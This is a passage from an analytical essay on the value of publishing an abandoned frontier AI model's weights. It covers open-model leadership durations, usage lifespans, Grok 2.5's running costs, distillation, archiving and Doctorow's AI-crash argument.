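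The formula also reduces each model to one overall score, but a model can fall behind on the index and still be the best at one task, as the invented Larkfield model was at Welsh. A smaller abandoned model could also be the best available to people with a single server without leading overall. In Tom's Hardware's account of the Mozilla report, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the leader.

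But small models improve quickly. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison noted that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, with 27 billion weights, had come within one point of GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion and was then two months old. Smaller models could therefore undercut a very large abandoned model on cost soon after its release, even while it was still slightly better.

Better open models will also appear only if rivals keep publishing weights, and rivals have become slower and more selective about doing so. RedMonk's analysts found that developers now wait longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, and that the reasons have shifted from safety reviews to commercial judgement, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. Meta published Llama 2's weights the day it announced the model, but took 96 days to publish Llama 3.1's. If the leading open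 developers stopped publishing altogether, an abandoned model could remain the best open model for years.

Another assumption is that the release itself does not help rivals. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. It used the same base model, and all the improvement came from further training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). If the licence allowed it, a well-funded company could do the same with an abandoned model's weights. The resulting model might then overtake the original, which would end the original's lead sooner but would also be a benefit of the release.

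### How long recent leaders held first place

The table lists the open-weight models that have held first place since July 2025. The order through Kimi K2.6 comes from Epoch AI's May 2026 scores, and the later rows draw on several rankings that do not always agree.

| Model | Developer | Weights available | Time in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | July 25, 2025 | 129 days |
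| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 1, 2025 | 57 days |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 27, 2026 | 70 days |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | April 7, 2026 | 13 days |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | April 20, 2026 | 57 days |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | June 16, 2026 | About 6 weeks |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Late July 2026 | 3 weeks to 3 months, depending on the ranking |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 5, 2026 | Still first on December 3 |

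A typical leader held first place for about two months. Some margins were tiny. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored less than a point more than the Qwen model it replaced, so another index might have reversed their order. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) lists Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro as tied for first at the end of April. Both had come out within the previous week, as had the model just behind them.

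A new leader might overtake an abandoned model a month earlier or later than the formula predicts, because new leaders arrive about every two months rather than continuously. The 4 months in the first case could be 3 or 5. The single month in the second could be 2 or nothing, so a developer in that position could not count on leading at all.

Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, describes a week in October 2026 when the French company Mistral and the American startup Reflection announced new models with their scores. Meta released a more capable model, Muse Spark Open, before either company had published its weights. Mistral published its weights in November, in the same week that the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

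Muse Spark Open closely resembles an abandoned model. Lambert thinks it is probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, and Meta had already moved on to version 1.3. When it was released, it was weaker than Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which were already two to three months old. It was still the strongest American open-weight model by a wide margin, which could matter to a company that avoids Chinese models.

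In the same article, Lambert asked why Moonshot and Z.ai had been quiet since the summer. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro a week later, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that it published the weights on November 5. That day, Raschka's tracker showed the model level with Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model released 64 days earlier. By December 3, no better open model had appeared, and the lag had grown to 93 days. HeadTopics scores Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337 on that date and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, at 368.

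Those two figures explain why trackers that measure the lag only on release days tend to report short lags. Raschka's release-day figures include 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. An average over every day, such as Epoch's for 2026, is the better value for L because it also includes the weeks between releases, when the leading open model is getting older.

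### Benchmarks and real work

Many people who use these models doubt that the gap is as small as the scores suggest. Epoch AI partly agrees and gives two reasons its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise the public scores. Leading closed developers also do not always release their best models, so the true frontier may be further ahead than the index shows.

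Kimi K3.1 Pro is a good test of the objection. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. That was less than a point below Claude Opus 5.5 and well above GPT-6 Astra. It did less well on Agent Arena, which ranks models on long tasks that users bring themselves. The ranking is based on whether users confirm that the job is done, whether they praise or complain, how often they have to correct the model, and how many of its commands fail. Over more than 17,500 sessions, Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models but 13th overall, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026).

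A rank of 13th cannot be converted into a number of months, because the models above it may include several versions from the same few companies. RedMonk found a similar gap earlier, with Kimi K3 ranking third on a well-known coding benchmark but tenth on a more practical index of tasks for AI agents, @IT reports. Benchmark makers have begun to respond, and Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in November 2026 so that developers cannot train on most of the test, according to PYMNTS.

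However, although the research firm SemiAnalysis believes nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, it considers GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that have made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, August 2026). AISI says its own tests probably underestimate open models slightly, because it did not tune its set-up to get the best out of them.

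If the sceptics are right that the lag is longer in real work than on the index, abandoned frontier models are more useful than the index implies, because open rivals would need longer to replace them. With a lag of 7 months instead of 4, a frontier model published at once would be the best open model for 7 months. Grok 2.5 was released after a delay of 12 months, so even with a 7-month lag, other open models would have passed it five months before anyone could download it.

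## How long people go on using a released model

People keep using a model after a better one appears. A leading open-weight model now holds first place for about two months, but models from 2023 took about a year and a half to reach peak use in scientific papers. How long an abandoned model would stay in use depends partly on who uses it and partly on how researchers measure use. They have counted papers, fine-tuned versions, online discussions and downloads, and their results range from six weeks to several years.

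### Papers that use a model

In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) followed 62 large language models through 108,514 papers that cited them between 2019 and 2025. Many authors mention a model such as GPT-3 only as background, so Trišović had GPT-4.1-mini read each sentence that cited a model, along with the surrounding text, and decide whether the authors had only referred to the model, used it, or trained it further. A paper counted as an adopter if at least one sentence showed its authors using or training the model to produce a scientific result, which excluded using a chatbot to polish the prose. In total, 22,504 papers qualified.

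In a test on hand-labelled sentences, the classifier mistook 6% of background mentions for use and found only 57.6% of the real uses. The missed uses lower every model's total, but they distort the timing only if the classifier misses a larger share in some years than in others.

Time to peak is a model's age when its use is highest, and lifespan is how long its use stays at or above half that peak. If 40 papers use a model in its first year, 100 in its second, 60 in its third and 30 in its fourth, its use peaks in the second year and stays above 50 papers a year for a little over two years. Both measures are relative to the model's own peak, so a model used only in a small field can have as long a lifespan as GPT-3.

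Yearly counts are uneven, so Trišović fitted a parabola to each model's figures and read the peak and half-peak points from the curve. Use clearly rose and then fell for 57 of the 62 models. Trišović set aside the other five, including a few whose use was still growing.

| Release year | Models | Time to peak | Approximate lifespan | Date of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 13 | 4.0 years | 5.8 years | Start of 2023 |
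| 2020 | 6 | 3.4 years | 5.0 years | Mid-2023 |
| 2021 | 6 | 2.9 years | 3.7 years | Late 2023 |
| 2022 | 14 | 2.0 years | 2.8 years | Start of 2024 |
| 2023 | 19 | 1.5 years | 2.1 years | Mid-2024 |

The times to peak come from Trišović's average curve for each release year, and the dates follow from adding them to the start of that year. The lifespans are rough figures that follow from the steepness of the same curves. If the height of the peak is 1, use at a distance of x years from the peak is 1 − bx², where b is larger for a steeper curve. Use falls to half when bx² = 0.5, so:

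**lifespan = 2√(0.5 / b)**

For 2019 models b is 0.06, which gives 5.8 years. For 2023 models it is 0.45, which gives 2.1 years.

Across the individual models, time to peak fell by about 27% with every later year of release, and lifespan fell by about 23%. These reductions compound, so a model released three years after another would take about 39% as long to peak (0.73³) and have a lifespan about 46% as long (0.77³).

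On that trend, scientific use of a model released in 2026 would peak after about seven months and stay above half the peak for about a year. But the sample contains no models from after 2023, and the figures for 2023 are weak because those models have only three yearly counts each. A parabola can pass exactly through any three points, so a good fit isn't evidence that the curve is right. When Trišović left out the 2023 models, the yearly reduction in time to peak fell from 27% to 23.5%, and leaving out the 2022 models as well lowered it to 17.9%. Trišović considers this a modest change, since the effect would have shrunk towards zero if it came only from having too few years of data. But 17.9% is a third less than 27%, and at that rate the 2026 model would take ten months to peak instead of seven.

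### Faster turnover or a single upheaval

Trišović calls the pattern a "capability treadmill", on which scientists move from model to model ever faster. The dates in the table's last column suggest another possible explanation. The releases span four years, but the peaks all fall within about eighteen months, between the start of 2023 and the middle of 2024.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. If these models and their successors drew scientists away from all older models at roughly the same time, use of a 2019 model would have peaked after about four years and use of a 2022 model after about two, without any steady acceleration. Trišović acknowledges that the data do not identify the cause.

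If turnover keeps accelerating, an abandoned model released today may lose scientists' interest within months. If the years around 2023 were exceptional, about eighteen months may still be a fair guess for its time to peak. It should become clear which explanation is right once models from 2024 and 2025 have been in use for a few more years.

### Whether openness helps

Trišović found no reliable sign that open-weight models stay in scientific use longer than closed ones, even though nobody can withdraw them, and reports that release year predicts lifespan better than openness, size or architecture. However, the study is a poor test of openness, because 53 of the 55 models in its subgroup comparison were open, and two closed models are far too few to show a difference either way.

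Ease of access may affect how many people use a model more than how long they use it. Models available through an API had about five times as many papers that used them as otherwise similar models, but this estimate is very uncertain because few models in the sample had an API. An abandoned model that no company offers as a service, like Grok 2.5, would probably start with fewer scientific users.

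The lifespans also describe only models that caught on, because Trišović required at least three years of observed use and excluded models that outsiders could never obtain, such as DeepMind's Chinchilla. An abandoned model might never catch on, especially if its release is long delayed. Trišović suggests that the competition a model faces matters more than its own qualities. If so, a model published a year late has probably used up part of its lifespan before release.

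Citations miss most use outside science, such as a company's internal software or a hobbyist's experiments. They also miss the use of models so familiar that researchers no longer cite them, which makes old, well-established models look shorter-lived than they are. Papers appear months after the work they describe, so use probably peaks somewhat earlier than citations do.

### A growth curve for derivatives

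Another sign of use is the number of derivatives that people make from a model. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, tried to predict this number from a model's early growth. They borrowed an equation that other researchers had developed for citations to scientific papers:

**c(t) = m(e^(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1)**

Here c(t) is the number of fine-tuned versions published by t months after the original model's release, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. Three parameters differ from model to model. Immediacy, μ, sets how soon the growth comes, longevity, σ, sets how far it spreads out over time, and relative fitness, λ, sets how large the total can become. Bhandari and colleagues fix the scaling constant, m, at 1, so the total approaches e^λ − 1.

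For a model with λ = 5, μ = 2 and σ = 1, the equation gives 10 fine-tuned versions after seven months, 30 after a year and 81 after two years. The total slowly approaches 147. With a smaller σ, most of that growth would happen within a few months.

Bhandari and colleagues say the curve fits most models well, but they give no overall measure of fit. Among the 50 models with the most fine-tuned versions, they mark ten as failed fits, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The fitting program returned the same three values for all ten, which suggests that it never adjusted its starting values.

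Some of the other values make no sense as forecasts. Alibaba's small Qwen1.5-0.5B has a λ of 21.2, which implies that people will eventually publish more than 1.6 billion fine-tuned versions of it. For Whisper-small, an OpenAI speech recognition model, λ is 294,605, and the implied total is too large to mean anything. The curve may closely fit the past growth of such models, but it can't be used to predict where that growth will end, so relying on it to forecast interest in an abandoned model would be unwise.

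In one study, 52 of 4,121 base models accounted for 80% of all fine-tuned versions. A newly released model is therefore much more likely to attract a few derivatives than to become a common starting point.

Bhandari and colleagues identified derivatives by their tags and names, so they missed poorly labeled versions. Any such count also misses versions that companies keep private. It can overstate use too, because someone may upload a fine-tuned model that nobody runs. A cumulative total never falls. When it levels off, people have stopped building on the model, but they may still be using it or its existing derivatives.

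### How quickly the discussion moves on

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights, gives each model a page where users can ask questions and propose changes. In *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025) collected this activity for 1,122,334 models between May 2022 and December 2024. Only 8.5% of the models had drawn any comments or proposed changes. On average, activity on a model lasted 43 days and involved about two people.

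Even models with at least 100 days of activity showed an early burst of comments, then a steep decline. After about 50 days the discussion settled at a low level, and for many models it stopped. Larger communities declined more sharply than smaller ones. Popularity usually helps ordinary open-source software last, because more users means more people who fix and extend the code. But outsiders can do little for a finished model except correct its documentation, and the developer usually prefers to use its computing power on a new one.

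Users had not left Hugging Face. The site had 769% more comments in the last three months of the study than in the first three. Choksi and colleagues followed models built for MLX, Apple's machine-learning software for its own computers, and found that discussion moved to each new release, with almost none continuing on earlier ones. The description of open-model users as nomads comes from this research.

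But the 43-day figure doesn't measure how long people used a model. Many of the comments came from people who could not get a model to run. Once they had solved the problem, they had no reason to post again, and they may have used the model for years. Much of the conversation about open models also takes place elsewhere, on Reddit and Discord. A short discussion does show that late users can expect little help, and if the model's developer has closed, there may be nobody to answer their questions.

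### Most models are hardly downloaded

Hugging Face (2026) reported in the spring that about half of the models on its site had fewer than 200 total downloads. According to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026), the figure was 85.6% by August, and 1.5% of repositories (the pages that hold models) accounted for 99.2% of downloads. news.baeke.info's *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (2026) traces these numbers to Hugging Face's mid-year analysis of 2.96 million repositories.

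The site's growth alone can't explain why the share of models with fewer than 200 downloads jumped from half to 85.6%. The site had a little over 2 million models at the time of the earlier figure, and even if every model added since then had fewer than 200 downloads, the share would have risen only to about two thirds. The two analyses must have counted differently, so neither figure is reliable as a precise number. By either count, a typical upload attracts almost no interest. A famous abandoned model would certainly do better in its first weeks, but publication alone does not guarantee lasting use.

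The spring report also attributed 49.6% of all downloads to the 200 most popular models, which is probably an error. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the same percentage for 2,875 models, each of which had been among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week since June 2020. Even so, downloads are very concentrated. In *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, Friedman (2026) found that the top 100 models accounted for 53.4% of the downloads of the 3,000 most downloaded models in July 2026.

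### How popularity shifts

Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal records up to August 2025, which contained 2.2 billion downloads, counting at most one download of each model per user per day. Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. Their dominance had lasted no more than a few years when their share collapsed, after the image generator Stable Diffusion came out and thousands of hobbyists began to publish their own versions of it. Downloads became more concentrated again in 2025, this time around the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which together accounted for 14% of recent downloads.

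The same records cast doubt on a forecast by Bhandari and colleagues, who used 20 days of data to predict that DeepSeek-R1 would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. In Longpre and colleagues' figures, the model accounted for 2.8% of downloads of models less than a year old, or at most 62 million downloads by August 2025. The two counts are not directly comparable, because Longpre and colleagues removed repeated downloads, but the forecast still looks far too high.

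Raw download totals can greatly overstate how much people use old models. For example, each automated test of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, downloads OPT-125M, a small Meta model from 2022 that hardly anyone uses. To remove such traffic, Longpre and colleagues usually count a download only if the model is less than a year old. This works well for comparing developers, but the filtered figures are useless for measuring how long people keep using a model, because they exclude all downloads after its first year.

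Download counts can also understate use. A company may download a model once and serve a million customers with it. Many people get a model from a group such as lmstudio-community, which publishes compressed copies that run on ordinary computers. Three such groups accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. If one of them compressed an abandoned model, the original page might show few downloads while thousands of people used the copies.

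### Old models that stay in use

The most downloaded model on Hugging Face, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is several years old. It turns a sentence into a list of numbers so that software can find other sentences with a similar meaning. TheCUBE Research reports that it was downloaded about 1.55 billion times in seven months of 2026, and that no model published that year reached the top 25. Automated systems surely account for many of those downloads, but much of the traffic probably comes from working products, such as search tools, rather than from tests like those that fetch OPT-125M.

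A company with such a tool has good reason to keep the old model, because lists of numbers from different models are not comparable and switching would mean processing its entire archive again. It would gain little by switching, since the old model already does the job and costs little to run. TheCUBE Research makes the same point about small models in general, which companies build into their software and then leave alone. Such models seldom attract attention. Only one of the 25 most downloaded models in 2026 was also among the 25 that users had "liked" most.

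Model size explains much of this. Among models that state their size, those with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all-time downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for about 1%. An abandoned frontier model would belong to the second group. Running it would cost a lot every day, so its users would have a strong reason to switch when a cheaper model matched it.

Regular successors also help keep a model in use. Alibaba's Qwen family includes models of many sizes, and people were adding about 180 to 210 derivatives a day in 2026. Qwen models had about 55 times as many downloads as Moonshot's, although Moonshot's were often more capable. People who build on a Qwen model can expect Alibaba to release another, which they can't expect with an abandoned model. The country where a model was developed may matter as well, since *The ATOM Report* (2026) finds signs that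 American models stay relatively popular long after their release.

Trišović compared models from before 2022 by how much of their peak use in science remained in 2025. The ten that had kept the most were all base models, which developers have not yet trained for a particular task. This is weak evidence that base models stay in use longer, because most of the older models in the sample were base models anyway. But it makes sense that a model people can adapt to many tasks would outlast one already trained for a particular task, which suggests that a developer should publish the base model of an abandoned project as well as the chat version.

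Choksi and colleagues also looked for models with sustained communities. Their list includes the multilingual model BLOOM, the speech recognition model Whisper-large-v2, the image generator Stable Diffusion v1-4 and Geneformer, which predicts patterns of gene activity in cells. Most of these models do something specific that users could not easily get elsewhere, and some had a person willing to help. Geneformer's maintainer answered users' questions, and outsiders improved its code. On Whisper's page, one Hugging Face employee wrote 29% of the comments, mostly to help people with technical problems.

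Two models on the list had no such support from their developer. The startup Coqui released XTTS-v2, which imitates a person's voice from a recording, and announced a couple of months later, in January 2024, that it was closing. Miqu 1 70b was leaked from Mistral, and the person who uploaded it could not license it to others. People kept discussing both models long enough for their communities to rank among the most persistent on the site. Both are also small enough for a well-equipped hobbyist to run at home, unlike a frontier model with trillions of weights.

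## What an overtaken model is still good for

The writer and technology activist Cory Doctorow expects open models to be among the few good things left after an AI crash. His argument applies better to small models than to large ones, and it is strongest if developers stop training better models. A large model that others have overtaken is usually too expensive for everyday work, but people can still use it occasionally, for example to train a smaller model or repeat an old experiment.

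### Doctorow's comparison with fibre

In *The AI that we'll have after AI*, an October 2025 post on his blog Pluralistic, Cory Doctorow wrote that he expects an AI crash to leave open models, skilled people looking for work, and cheap GPUs (the chips that run most large AI models). He doesn't think this would make up for the damage. The American telecom company WorldCom left a great deal of fibre-optic cable in the ground when it collapsed in 2002 after an enormous accounting fraud, and Doctorow wrote that his own internet connection ran over old WorldCom fibre that AT&T had bought.

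In *The AI-Bubble's Most Likely Endgame Looks to Be Not Apocalypse*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) thinks closed models will be a poor business because they cost a lot to run and rivals soon match them. But he thinks the money spent on them would leave better models for everyone, upgraded power grids, reusable GPUs and millions of open code repositories, which he calls "useful compost". His forecast assumes that investors finance the boom mostly with equity. That assumption has become less safe. In October 2026, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported that Elon Musk said SpaceX had secured $40 billion in debt to buy GPUs.

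Model weights, like optical fibre, don't wear out. Doctorow said in a talk transcribed as *fibre in the ground* that fibre lasts because it is just glass, and a copy of a model's file will still be the same model in twenty years. But an old cable can carry a new film, while a model contains only information from its training. Grok 2.5, which xAI trained in 2024, has no information about later events, laws or software. A user can paste newer documents into the prompt, which helps with facts but does not make the model more capable.

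Further training can improve an old model, somewhat as phone companies can increase an old cable's capacity by replacing the equipment at its ends. This takes a skilled team and preferably the original data, because training on new text alone tends to erase some of what the model learned earlier. After a bankruptcy, the team has left and the data may be unavailable.

Old cable also has less competition than an old model. A rival would have to dig new trenches to replace the cable, but a better model can appear within months and may also be free to download. However, any number of people can copy a model's weights, whereas only AT&T got the cable.

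In *What Kind of Bubble is AI?* (2023), Doctorow argued that the largest models would be very expensive to run even if someone bought the model and its servers for pennies on the dollar. In *AI companies will fail. We can salvage something from the wreckage* (2026), he predicted that most of them would disappear when investment stopped, because keeping the data centres running would not be profitable. He expects people to keep using small models, and runs several on a laptop that has no GPU. His argument is therefore weak support for publishing an abandoned frontier model.

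### Fixed tasks and private use

Doctorow's best example of a lasting use is a voice assistant for a dishwasher, which the engineer Pete Warden demonstrated on a chip that costs a few dollars. The owner presses a button and describes the problem, and the device answers aloud from the dishwasher's manual. The manual doesn't change after the dishwasher leaves the factory, so the assistant's knowledge stays current. In an interview in Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026), Doctorow compared AI to a word-processor plugin, an ordinary feature that some people find useful. Such a feature can be useful without being the most advanced of its kind.

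A chip that costs a few dollars cannot run a frontier model, and a task as simple as the dishwasher's does not need one. Companies pay for large models to do harder work, such as long programming jobs, where better models get better results. A company might still keep an old model for a hard task if it had spent months testing that model and would have to repeat the tests on a replacement.

Warden's device never connects to the internet, so it cannot leak its owner's data. Large models can offer the same privacy to an organisation with its own servers. Dell's platform lists Grok 2.5 as compatible with its XE9680 server, but the platform's copy of xAI's page now carries a notice that the model is deprecated and may be removed. Anyone who has the weights can keep running the model, but may have to maintain the software alone.

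Privacy is a good reason to prefer an open-weight model to a closed one, but an old open-weight model keeps data no safer than a new one that runs on the same server under an acceptable licence.

### What Grok 2.5 costs to run

Spheron's *Deploy Grok 2.5 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out GPUs, explains how much memory the model needs. Grok 2.5's 269.5 billion weights take up 539 GB at two bytes each, which matches xAI's figure of about 500 GB, given in slightly larger units. Split across eight GPUs, that is 67 GB each. Rounding every weight to one byte halves this to about 34 GB, but the GPUs also need room for the text they are processing, so xAI asks for more than 40 GB on each.

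Grok 2.5 uses only about 115 billion of its weights for each token (a word or part of one). All the weights must still stay in memory, because the next token may use different ones.

The table shows what eight suitable GPUs cost to rent. The prices come from Spheron, Unit Price Index's *Cloud GPU Rental*, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) and IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026). The EconoTimes figures are its single-GPU prices multiplied by eight.

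| Eight GPUs | Memory on each | Rent per hour | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 gaming cards, 48 GB version | 48 GB | $3.74 | Unit Price Index, December 2026 |
| A100 | 80 GB | $14.36 | Spheron, July 2026 |
| H100, price in actual transactions | 80 GB | $21.92 | EconoTimes, October 2026 |
| H100, median advertised price | 80 GB | $28.24 | EconoTimes, October 2026 |
| H100, reserved from Amazon | 80 GB | $47.76 | IntuitionLabs, October 2026 |

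The gaming cards are cheap, but they lack the fast links that let eight GPUs share the work efficiently. Eight H100s, at about $22 an hour together, are more realistic and would cost $192,000 to run for a whole year.

The cheap GPUs Doctorow predicted have not arrived. Asianet Newsable cites figures from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with a stake in the AI boom, showing that H100 rents had risen 35% since January 2026 and H200 rents 160%. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. In the spring, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* named demand for open models such as GLM and Kimi K2.5 as one cause. Rents for the oldest GPUs have fallen, from a median of $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*. But these appear to be GPUs from before 2020, most of which have too little memory to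 run Grok 2.5.

The cost of a model's output depends on how many tokens the rented server produces:

**cost per million tokens = hourly rent × 1,000,000 / (tokens per second × 3,600)**

Published speed tests of Grok 2.5 are hard to find, but tests of DeepSeek-R1 on servers with H200 GPUs give a rough idea. Artificial Analysis (2025) measured about 600 tokens per second with 16 requests running at once. dstack's *DeepSeek R1 inference performance* reports up to 4,176 tokens per second for live requests and 6,311 for work that can wait. At $22 an hour, a million tokens would cost about $10.20, $1.46 and $0.97 respectively.

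The estimates understate the cost of running Grok 2.5. An H200 is faster than an H100, and DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion weights for each token, about a third as many as Grok 2.5. On a busy server, where computation limits speed, Grok 2.5 might cost three times the estimates, or $3 to $4.50 per million tokens.

DeepSeek's V4 Flash is far more capable than Grok 2.5 and much cheaper. Willison gives its price as $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens. It is about the same size as Grok 2.5, with 284 billion weights, but uses only 13 billion of them for each token. Anyone who uses Grok 2.5 every day is therefore probably paying more than ten times what V4 Flash would cost.

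Grok 2 compares just as unfavourably with a small model of similar ability. Epoch AI's *Grok-2 (Dec 2024)* gives it a score of 130 on its index, which ranked it 4th of 85 models at its release and 157th of 241 more recently. Phi-4, a 14-billion-weight open model that Microsoft released on the same day, scored 129. At one byte per weight, Phi-4 fits on a 24 GB card that Unit Price Index lists at $0.16 an hour.

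The card would match Grok 2.5's cost of $1.46 per million tokens if it produced 30 tokens per second, which it could probably do for a single user. If it served several users at once and reached 300 tokens per second, the cost would fall to 15 cents. But Phi-4 does worse than Grok 2 on some tests, such as LiveBench, a set of varied tasks on which Phi-4 scored 42% and Grok 2 scored 54%. Small models also tend to know fewer facts.

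Compression narrows the gap but doesn't close it. At half a byte per weight, Grok 2.5 would take up about 135 GB and fit on four 48 GB gaming cards, which rent for $1.82 an hour. To match V4 Flash's output price, the cards would have to produce nearly 1,900 tokens per second, which is unlikely with a model this large. Compressing the model this much would also make it somewhat less accurate.

In 2023, Doctorow thought electricity would keep giant models expensive to run after a crash. For a model the size of Grok 2.5, the hardware costs much more than the electricity. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, which costs around $1 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, before cooling. If GPUs sold for a tenth of their present price, as Doctorow imagined in his later talk, running an old frontier model might become affordable. Newer and smaller models would become cheaper to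 run too, so people would still need a reason to choose the old one.

### Derivatives and distillation

High running costs matter less to people who need a model for only a few days, for example to fine-tune it or merge it with another. By August 2026, xAI's page for Grok 2.5 listed seven fine-tuned versions, one merged model and ten compressed versions, which only make the model easier to run. The page also showed 92 requests for a company to host the model, so a few people wanted to use it without running it themselves.

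Developers normally build on the best model available. Z.ai, for example, turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 when GLM-5.2 was only two months old. An abandoned model will attract derivatives after others have overtaken it only if it offers something they lack, as the invented Larkfield model did with Welsh.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. In 2023, Doctorow observed that small models come from big ones and worried that small models would stop improving if the big ones disappeared. Publishing a large model's weights would keep it available for distillation.

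DeepSeek has shown how well the method can work. When it released R1 in January 2025, it also published six smaller models, made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by R1. The version with 32 billion weights outscored OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests of mathematics and programming.

The large model's running cost is a minor obstacle here. Generating 800,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each would take 4 billion tokens, which would cost $18,000 at the pessimistic estimate of $4.50 per million tokens for Grok 2.5. The developer would pay this once and could then use only the small model.

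Weights are also better for distillation than a closed model's API. With the weights, a developer can train a small model on the probability of every possible next token, instead of only the token the large model chose. The terms of closed models usually forbid using their outputs to train competing models, so a published model may be the best one a small developer can legally distil. But the developer would normally choose a newer open model if its licence allowed distillation.

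According to Spheron, Grok 2.5's ban on training other general-purpose models rules out distilling it into a different model. The licence also requires anyone who distributes a derivative to display "Powered by xAI". A developer that wants an abandoned model to have lasting benefits should choose a licence that permits distillation, one of the few uses where the model's large size can be an advantage.

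### Archived weights

Storing a model costs almost nothing compared with running it. Grok 2.5 fits on an ordinary one-terabyte disk, and a researcher could repeat an old experiment on eight rented H100s for about $530 a day. Researchers can still download OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, and repeat experiments on it.

An old AI model has value as a historical record even if it performs poorly. In the Salon interview, Doctorow defended the automatic copying of websites, arguing that otherwise nobody could see what used to be on a news site's home page. Similarly, a historian who wants to know what answers millions of people received from a chatbot in 2024 needs that year's model, with its mistakes and outdated knowledge as part of the evidence.

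The weights alone may not be enough to repeat an experiment correctly. According to Spheron, Grok 2.5 needs the program SGLang, version 0.5.1 or later, and a tokenizer file that SGLang doesn't find by default. It also needs a special marker between conversation turns. Without the marker, the model gives worse answers, which look like a fault in the model. A researcher in 2036 could easily publish a wrong result for this reason. An archive should therefore keep a working copy of the software, the instructions and a few sample answers to check against.

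### One failed company or a whole industry

Models become obsolete because better ones appear. In the Salon interview, Doctorow suggested that AI's environmental impact might not grow if people used existing models instead of making new ones. If people stopped making new models, released ones would become obsolete very slowly. But if only one company fails, its competitors keep training new models, and its model becomes obsolete as fast as any other.

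The earlier formula for an abandoned model's lead can include the speed of progress. L is again the open lag in months, g is how far the abandoned model was behind the frontier at its completion, and d is the release delay. Other open models need L − g months' worth of progress to catch up. If a crash at the time of the model's completion cuts the speed of progress to a fraction r of what it was, they will take longer:

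**months as the best open model = (L − g)/r − d**

The table assumes a lag of 4 months and a model that matched the frontier.

| Speed of progress after the crash | Lead if published at once | Lead if published after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 months | None |
| Half | 8 months | None |
| A quarter | 16 months | 4 months |
| Zero | Unlimited | Unlimited |

A long bankruptcy would reduce the model's value much less if AI training slowed severely across the industry. A year in court would put the model eight months behind the best open one if only its developer failed and rivals kept training, but it would not change the model's rank if all training stopped.

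Doctorow thinks a severe crash is likely, and says in the Pluralistic post that he would not be surprised if none of the giant models stayed online. DeLong also expects a crash but gives a reason to doubt that training would stop. He thinks Google, Facebook and Amazon are spending on AI mainly to protect their existing monopolies, so they would have reason to continue even if selling AI never became profitable.

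Chinese developers might also keep developing open models. They publish most of the leading ones, and Doctorow himself credits them with achieving a great deal on weaker chips because of US export controls. If an American crash left them largely unharmed, open models would improve almost as fast as before.

The other things Doctorow says the crash would leave behind, cheap GPUs and skilled engineers looking for work, could also shorten the useful life of old models. Universities and small companies could then afford to train new models. That would be a good result, but the new models would soon overtake the ones that failed companies had published.

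Another objection to publishing abandoned models after a general crash is that the best open models would already be public. In the Financial Times' *Open source could pop the AI bubble*, the president of the Mozilla Foundation suggests that open models may cause the crash by showing investors that the leading developers have no durable advantage. If he is right, open models will be close to the frontier before any of the closed developers fail.

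Publishing a frontier model after training had stopped everywhere would only close the remaining gap between open and closed models. If open models lag by 4 months, that gap is about 5 to 8 points on Epoch AI's index, or at most a third of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The gain would last indefinitely, but many users would hardly notice it.

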